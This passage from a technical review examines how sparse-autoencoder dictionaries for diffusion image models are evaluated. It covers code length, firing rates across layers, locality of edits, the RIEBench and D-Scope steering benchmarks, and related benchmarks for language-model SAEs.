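The shortest code isn't always the best, because an empty code takes no bits. Code lengths should therefore be compared only between dictionaries with similar errors. Fel and colleagues chose an acceptable error by degrading DINOv3's activations until its performance on other tasks worsened. They could remove 20 per cent of the variance before classification and segmentation suffered, but only about 10 per cent before depth estimation did. With the 20 per cent limit, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. For a diffusion model, the limit could be a maximum LPIPS after splicing.

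### How to compare layers with different resolutions

Using the same k in two layers is fair only if their maps have the same number of positions. Lei and Yao's four blocks meet this condition, but many pairs of U-Net layers don't. Suppose one layer has 16×16 positions and 5,120 features, and another has 32×32 positions and 2,560 features. With k = 10, the first needs about 49,000 bits per image and the second about 188,000. To match the first, the second would have to average only 2.6 active features per position.

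A fairer comparison would go as follows:

1. Use the same prompts, seeds, denoising steps and guidance passes for both layers.
2. Train dictionaries with several values of k for each layer.
3. Splice them in, and calculate how much of the damage from mean ablation each one recovers.
4. Compare bits per image between dictionaries that recover the same share.

If calculating bits is too much trouble, matching the total number of coefficients per image is still better than matching k.

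Comparing firing rates across layers also requires a common grid. One can divide the 32×32 map into 2×2 squares and count a feature as active in a square if it fires at any of the four positions. However, this raises the rate of scattered features. A feature that fires independently at 1 per cent of positions is active in 3.9 per cent of squares, while one that fires in large patches stays close to 1 per cent. Reporting the rate by position, by square and by image would show whether two layers differ in how often their features fire, or only in how finely they divide the picture.

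## Do better dictionary scores bring better control over images?

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction, splicing and sparsity and still lack a feature that turns a green dress red. Researchers have to edit images with individual features to find out whether it has one.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature's coefficient can show where a concept is present. An edit adds the feature's direction to the model's activations, and whether the concept then appears in the image depends on how later layers respond. If they barely respond to that direction, a feature can track a concept perfectly and still hardly change the image.

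Xu and colleagues found a SANA-Sprint feature that detects nudity well. On 118 held-out images it had an AUROC of 0.980, meaning an image with nudity scored higher than one without in 98 per cent of pairs. That could be enough for a content filter, but the test did not use the feature's decoder direction.

Surkov and colleagues found several features that detect image content better than they produce it. In mid.0, one feature fired on the lower right of faces and another on necks, but strengthening or weakening features in this block usually had very subtle effects. In up.0.0, a feature that fired on pavilions also did not have the expected effect.

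In language models, steering with a feature can also produce something other than what the feature detects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied features that fired most strongly where a chatbot says it is not human. Steering with them gave one model a contemplative voice and made another speak as "we".

### Why splicing can't test single features

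Splicing tests all the active features together, so it can't show whether each one is useful on its own. Suppose a layer represents "red" with direction u and "dress" with direction v, and every dress in the test images is red. One dictionary has the features u and v. Another has u + ½v and ½v. When both features have a coefficient of 1, either dictionary returns u + v, so the spliced images are identical. But using the second dictionary's first feature to make a wall red would also add part of the dress concept.

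Splicing also uses only the coefficients that occur naturally, while steering often pushes a feature far beyond its usual range or activates it in places where it would never normally fire. A test with 100 prompts will probably miss rare features. The Taj Mahal feature from an earlier section, which fires in one image in 10,000, has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in such a test.

### How specific are the features?

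Surkov and colleagues measured specificity by taking ten images from the top 5 per cent for each feature and calculating their average pairwise CLIP similarity:

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57, and images made from the same prompt scored 0.89. SAE features are therefore more specific than neurons, though only slightly in mid.0. This is evidence about detection, since the calculation involves no edits.

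For down.2.1, they also tested whether features produce what they detect. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature after seeing images on which it fired. They then switched on each feature alone, using the empty-prompt edits described earlier. The CLIP similarity between the resulting images and the captions was 0.19, a little over halfway from the score for random images (0.12) to the score for images generated directly from the captions (0.25). GPT-4o never saw the edited images, so this is good evidence that many features produce roughly what they detect. The other three blocks have no such score because GPT-4o's captions for their features were unsatisfactory.

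### Do the effects stay in place?

To measure locality, Surkov and colleagues used the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they strengthened or weakened features where they were already firing. They compared pixels where the feature was fairly active with pixels where its coefficient was zero. These are the average changes, on the scale from 0 to 765 used earlier:

| Block | Weakened (−5), inside / outside | Strengthened (+5), inside / outside |
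| --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 124.2 / 94.4 | 101.4 / 78.7 |
| mid.0 | 39.4 / 18.5 | 33.2 / 15.2 |
| up.0.0 | 77.7 / 23.7 | 63.6 / 23.3 |
| up.0.1 | 73.1 / 16.4 | 68.6 / 21.9 |

The paper's caption gives the order as outside, then inside. That is probably a mistake, because the text describes stronger effects inside the active area for up.0.0 and up.0.1, and the example images show the same.

The edit adds nothing where a feature's coefficient is zero, so any change there comes from later layers spreading the effect. Strengthening features in down.2.1 changes the image outside the active area 78 per cent as much as inside it, compared with 32 per cent in up.0.1. A low locality score isn't always a fault, because a composition feature may need to affect the whole scene, but it is a problem for someone who wants to change only one object, such as a hat.

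### RIEBench: moving features between two images

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench to test whether features can carry a visual change from one image to another. It adapts prompts from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. An example works like this:

1. Generate two images from the same starting noise, one with the original prompt ("a cute little bunny with big eyes") and one with "pig" in place of "bunny".
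2. Use a segmentation model to outline the bunny and the pig.
3. Average each feature's coefficient inside each outline, and rank the features by how much more they contribute to the pig.
4. Generate the bunny image again, adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.
5. Measure LPIPS to the original image and CLIP similarity to the edited prompt.

The ranking compares shares of the total, so a feature doesn't rank highly just because all coefficients are larger in one image:

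importance = s(pig) / sum of all s(pig) − s(bunny) / sum of all s(bunny)

The edits fall into nine categories: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The team checked the first 50 examples in each category by hand and kept those where both images and outlines were correct. This left 296 examples, with between 20 (pose) and 47 (style) in each category.

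A good edit raises CLIP similarity without raising LPIPS much. Varying the number and strength of the features gives a curve for comparing methods at the same LPIPS. The SAE features did better than neurons in every category except deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. They also beat a simple form of activation steering, which transfers the block's whole update instead of selected features.

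The advantage over activation steering calls for caution because Surkov and colleagues describe activation steering as highly effective and present the results as curves without margins of error. Both methods also need the edited image before they can make the edit, so RIEBench tests the features rather than providing a practical way to edit images.

RIEBench suggests that edits transferring hundreds of features need a dictionary that reconstructs well, unlike the single-feature edits discussed earlier. As the number of transferred features grows, the SAE edit gets closer to transferring the whole update, apart from the reconstruction error.

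The published comparison uses one SAE setting throughout (k = 160 and 5,120 features), so it can't show whether a higher EV gives better edits. Yeung and colleagues compared two SAEs with different EVs, but the steering test described earlier was too imprecise to distinguish them. The test therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that their method doesn't make steering worse.

### Choosing a feature from a text query

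The *D-Scope* benchmark by Xu and colleagues is closer to how someone might use a dictionary. The user types a query such as "red dress", and the method picks one feature without first generating an image of one. For each feature, it averages SigLIP 2's vectors for the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, giving more weight to stronger activations. It then picks the feature whose average best matches the query.

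In direct retrieval, the query is "red dress", which can return a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", so that the match depends more on the colour. The method then adds the chosen feature's direction to the real activations inside the outline of the dress, at every denoising step.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 target concepts with ten contexts each. The concepts cover colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). In half the cases, the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a conflicting one, such as a green dress.

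Xu and colleagues tested their 15 layer-14 dictionaries for SANA-Sprint and the matching 15 for Nitro-1-PixArt. In a third setting, they applied SANA-Sprint's dictionaries unchanged to SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate.

The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the edited object. Xu and colleagues compare it with the gain from a dense reference. To build that reference, they generate the image from the full target prompt and take the average difference in activations between the two versions of the object. Here are the results with contrastive retrieval:

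| Setting | Gain from dense reference | Best dictionary | Average of 15 dictionaries | LPIPS outside the object, dense / average dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.0388 | 86% | 79% | 0.147 / 0.160 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.0290 | 78% | 69% | 0.060 / 0.052 |
| SANA | 0.0348 | 86% | 82% | 0.219 / 0.239 |

The percentages are shares of the dense gain. One feature, chosen without seeing the target image, gets impressively close to that gain. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change, while states and shapes were harder.

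Stronger edits did not reliably preserve the rest of the image. Contrastive retrieval gave a larger gain than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons. Side effects, measured by LPIPS outside the object, fell for eight of the 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and 14 on Nitro, but rose for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because retrieval selects features only by what activates them, while side effects depend on what a feature's direction does to the model.

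### Do the dictionary scores predict the gain?

Four of the SANA-Sprint dictionaries show how poorly EV predicts control in this benchmark:

| Dictionary | EV | L0 | Searchable features | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1, centred on average | 0.946 | 87 | 15,754 | 0.0334 |
| TopK, not centred | 0.964 | 64 | 14,206 | 0.0321 |
| TopK, centred on average | 0.965 | 64 | 18,298 | 0.0317 |
| JumpReLU, not centred | 0.967 | 110 | 2,255 | 0.0256 |

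The first dictionary had the largest gain of all 15, and the last had the smallest. Without the LayerNorm dictionaries, whose EV is on a different scale, the rank correlation between EV and gain is about −0.2 for SANA-Sprint and −0.5 for Nitro.

These correlations don't show that accurate reconstruction harms control, because each uses only 12 dictionaries, all with an EV between 0.92 and 0.98, and the type of SAE varies along with EV. A dictionary with an EV of 0.3 might well steer badly. But within the range researchers would normally choose from, picking the highest EV would not have found the best dictionary for steering.

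The number of searchable features matters when it is very small. In every setting, the three weakest dictionaries were the JumpReLU ones without centring, which also had the fewest searchable features. Among the other 12, dictionaries with more searchable features tended to produce larger gains on SANA-Sprint and SANA but smaller gains on Nitro. For example, an uncentred L1 dictionary for Nitro with only 1,583 searchable features gained 0.0226, while a centred TopK dictionary with 18,189 gained 0.0185.

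Centring follows a similar pattern. For L1 and JumpReLU, it greatly enlarged the index and improved the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were L1 dictionaries on Nitro with contrastive retrieval. For TopK, which already had plenty of searchable features, centring did not help consistently, and on SANA-Sprint it lowered the gain every time. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only eight centred dictionaries, each tested with two retrieval methods, and the SANA-Sprint dictionaries appear again in the SANA results.

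The retrieval method mattered about as much as the dictionary. On SANA-Sprint, switching from direct to contrastive retrieval raised the average gain from 0.0218 to 0.0306. With contrastive retrieval, the gap between the best and worst dictionaries was 0.0078. A low steering score could therefore mean that the dictionary lacks a suitable feature or that the search missed one.

The best dictionary also depends on the kind of edit. Xu and colleagues tried to suppress ten artistic styles, using one feature per style and requiring at least 90 per cent accuracy on other styles and on objects. An uncentred TopK dictionary worked best for SANA-Sprint and a centred JumpReLU one for Nitro, whereas L1 dictionaries had been best at adding attributes in both models. Suppression with these TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries succeeded in 53.8 per cent of images for SANA-Sprint and 44.0 per cent for Nitro,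 compared with 3.5 and 1.2 per cent when the intervention used another style's feature.

### Two reasons to discount the gains

The first problem is how the benchmark sets the strength of each edit. For every case and seed, Xu and colleagues try ten strengths and report the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score, so some of that score will be luck. If the edits did nothing and the ten scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would still average about 0.015. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring strengths give similar images.

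The dense reference gets the same advantage, but this can still inflate the percentages. If the true gains were 0.020 for the feature and 0.030 for the reference, the feature would achieve 67 per cent of the reference's gain. Adding 0.010 to both raises that to 75 per cent.

Choosing the strength this way may also exaggerate the damage outside the object, because side effects matter only for breaking ties. A user might accept a slightly weaker red to keep the background intact. Choosing one strength per dictionary on some of the cases and reporting results on the rest would be fairer. Steering with random features would show how much of the gain comes from selection alone.

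The second problem is that the benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, to help choose the strength, and to score the result. If SigLIP 2 gives grey objects high scores for "metal", a search for "metal chair" could return a feature for grey, and a grey wooden chair would score well. This could favour the retrieved features over the dense reference, which doesn't use SigLIP 2 to find its direction. Scores from a different model, or from people, would be more convincing. The style experiment avoids this problem by using separate classifiers, and it includes a control with the wrong feature, so it is better evidence that single features have specific effects.

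### Evidence from language models

Much larger comparisons of dictionaries exist for language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. One measure, RAVEL, tests whether an edit can change a model's answer about which country Paris is in from France to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. How well an SAE traded off sparsity against reconstruction did not reliably predict its other results. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained as nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs at typical sparsity but did best on five of the eight measures.

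Some of those measures have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Results on two of the five measures that favoured Matryoshka SAEs could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, and Chanin recommends dropping both. The audit also compared four similar Matryoshka designs across three training seeds. On nine of the scores, a different design scored best with each seed.

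Reconstruction error (MSE) separated the SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure, but it is only loosely related to usefulness, and many of the more relevant measures are noisy. Noise is also a concern in *D-Scope*, which has only one training run per dictionary, so a difference such as 0.0334 versus 0.0321 could disappear with another run.

For steering, the choice of feature may matter more than the choice of dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words its direction corresponds to. The output score measures how much strengthening the feature makes the model produce the words its direction corresponds to. Few features scored highly on both. One feature activated reliably on the word "primary", but strengthening it a lot only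 made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a feature with a high output score for "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues then kept only features with a high output score and tested them on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The SAE scores were roughly three times those published with AxBench. But the gain over the team's own unfiltered run was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Filtering also seems to drop the concepts whose features don't work, which makes the average easier to raise. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07.

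An image version of the output score seems practical for one-step generators. One could add each feature on an empty prompt, as Surkov and colleagues did, and compare the image with the patches that activate the feature. Retrieval could then skip features that detect a concept without producing it. A dictionary of 5,120 features would need 5,120 passes through the denoiser. Filtering features using the decoder alone might take less compute. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the angles between a language-model feature and its neighbours partly predict how hard that feature is to steer with.

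### Should control be the standard?

Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge SAEs by properties that practitioners care about, and that no single score can combine them. There are good reasons to judge SAEs this way. Chanin points out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with. But anyone can check whether an edit turned a dress red, and a high EV doesn't make up for a dictionary failing at its intended task.

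Judging dictionaries only by control is a problem because other methods often control the model better. In *D-Scope*, the dense reference beat every dictionary. Generating the image from the new prompt did about as well on SANA-Sprint (a gain of 0.0379), though it changed far more of the surroundings. If editing were the only goal, a dictionary would have to be more precise, less compute-intensive or easier to inspect than these alternatives to be worth using.

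Others want a dictionary to describe the model faithfully, even if it gives no control. Yeung and colleagues, for example, also used their prompt-switching experiment to check whether their features could identify when the change entered the image. Features can pass this test and help explain how an image forms without being good editing tools. Similarly, if a block detects pavilions but later layers don't use the signal, a faithful dictionary should include a pavilion feature, even though strengthening it doesn't change the image.

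That view also has a weakness, because people can defend features that fail every test by calling them faithful. The best response is to test predictions rather than edits. Someone who thinks later layers ignore the pavilion feature should predict that removing it will leave the image unchanged, and that removing another feature will make the pavilion disappear. Experiments could disprove either prediction, and neither requires the feature to be useful for editing. For a dictionary meant for editing, though, I would give more weight to a steering test on the intended kind of edit than to EV.
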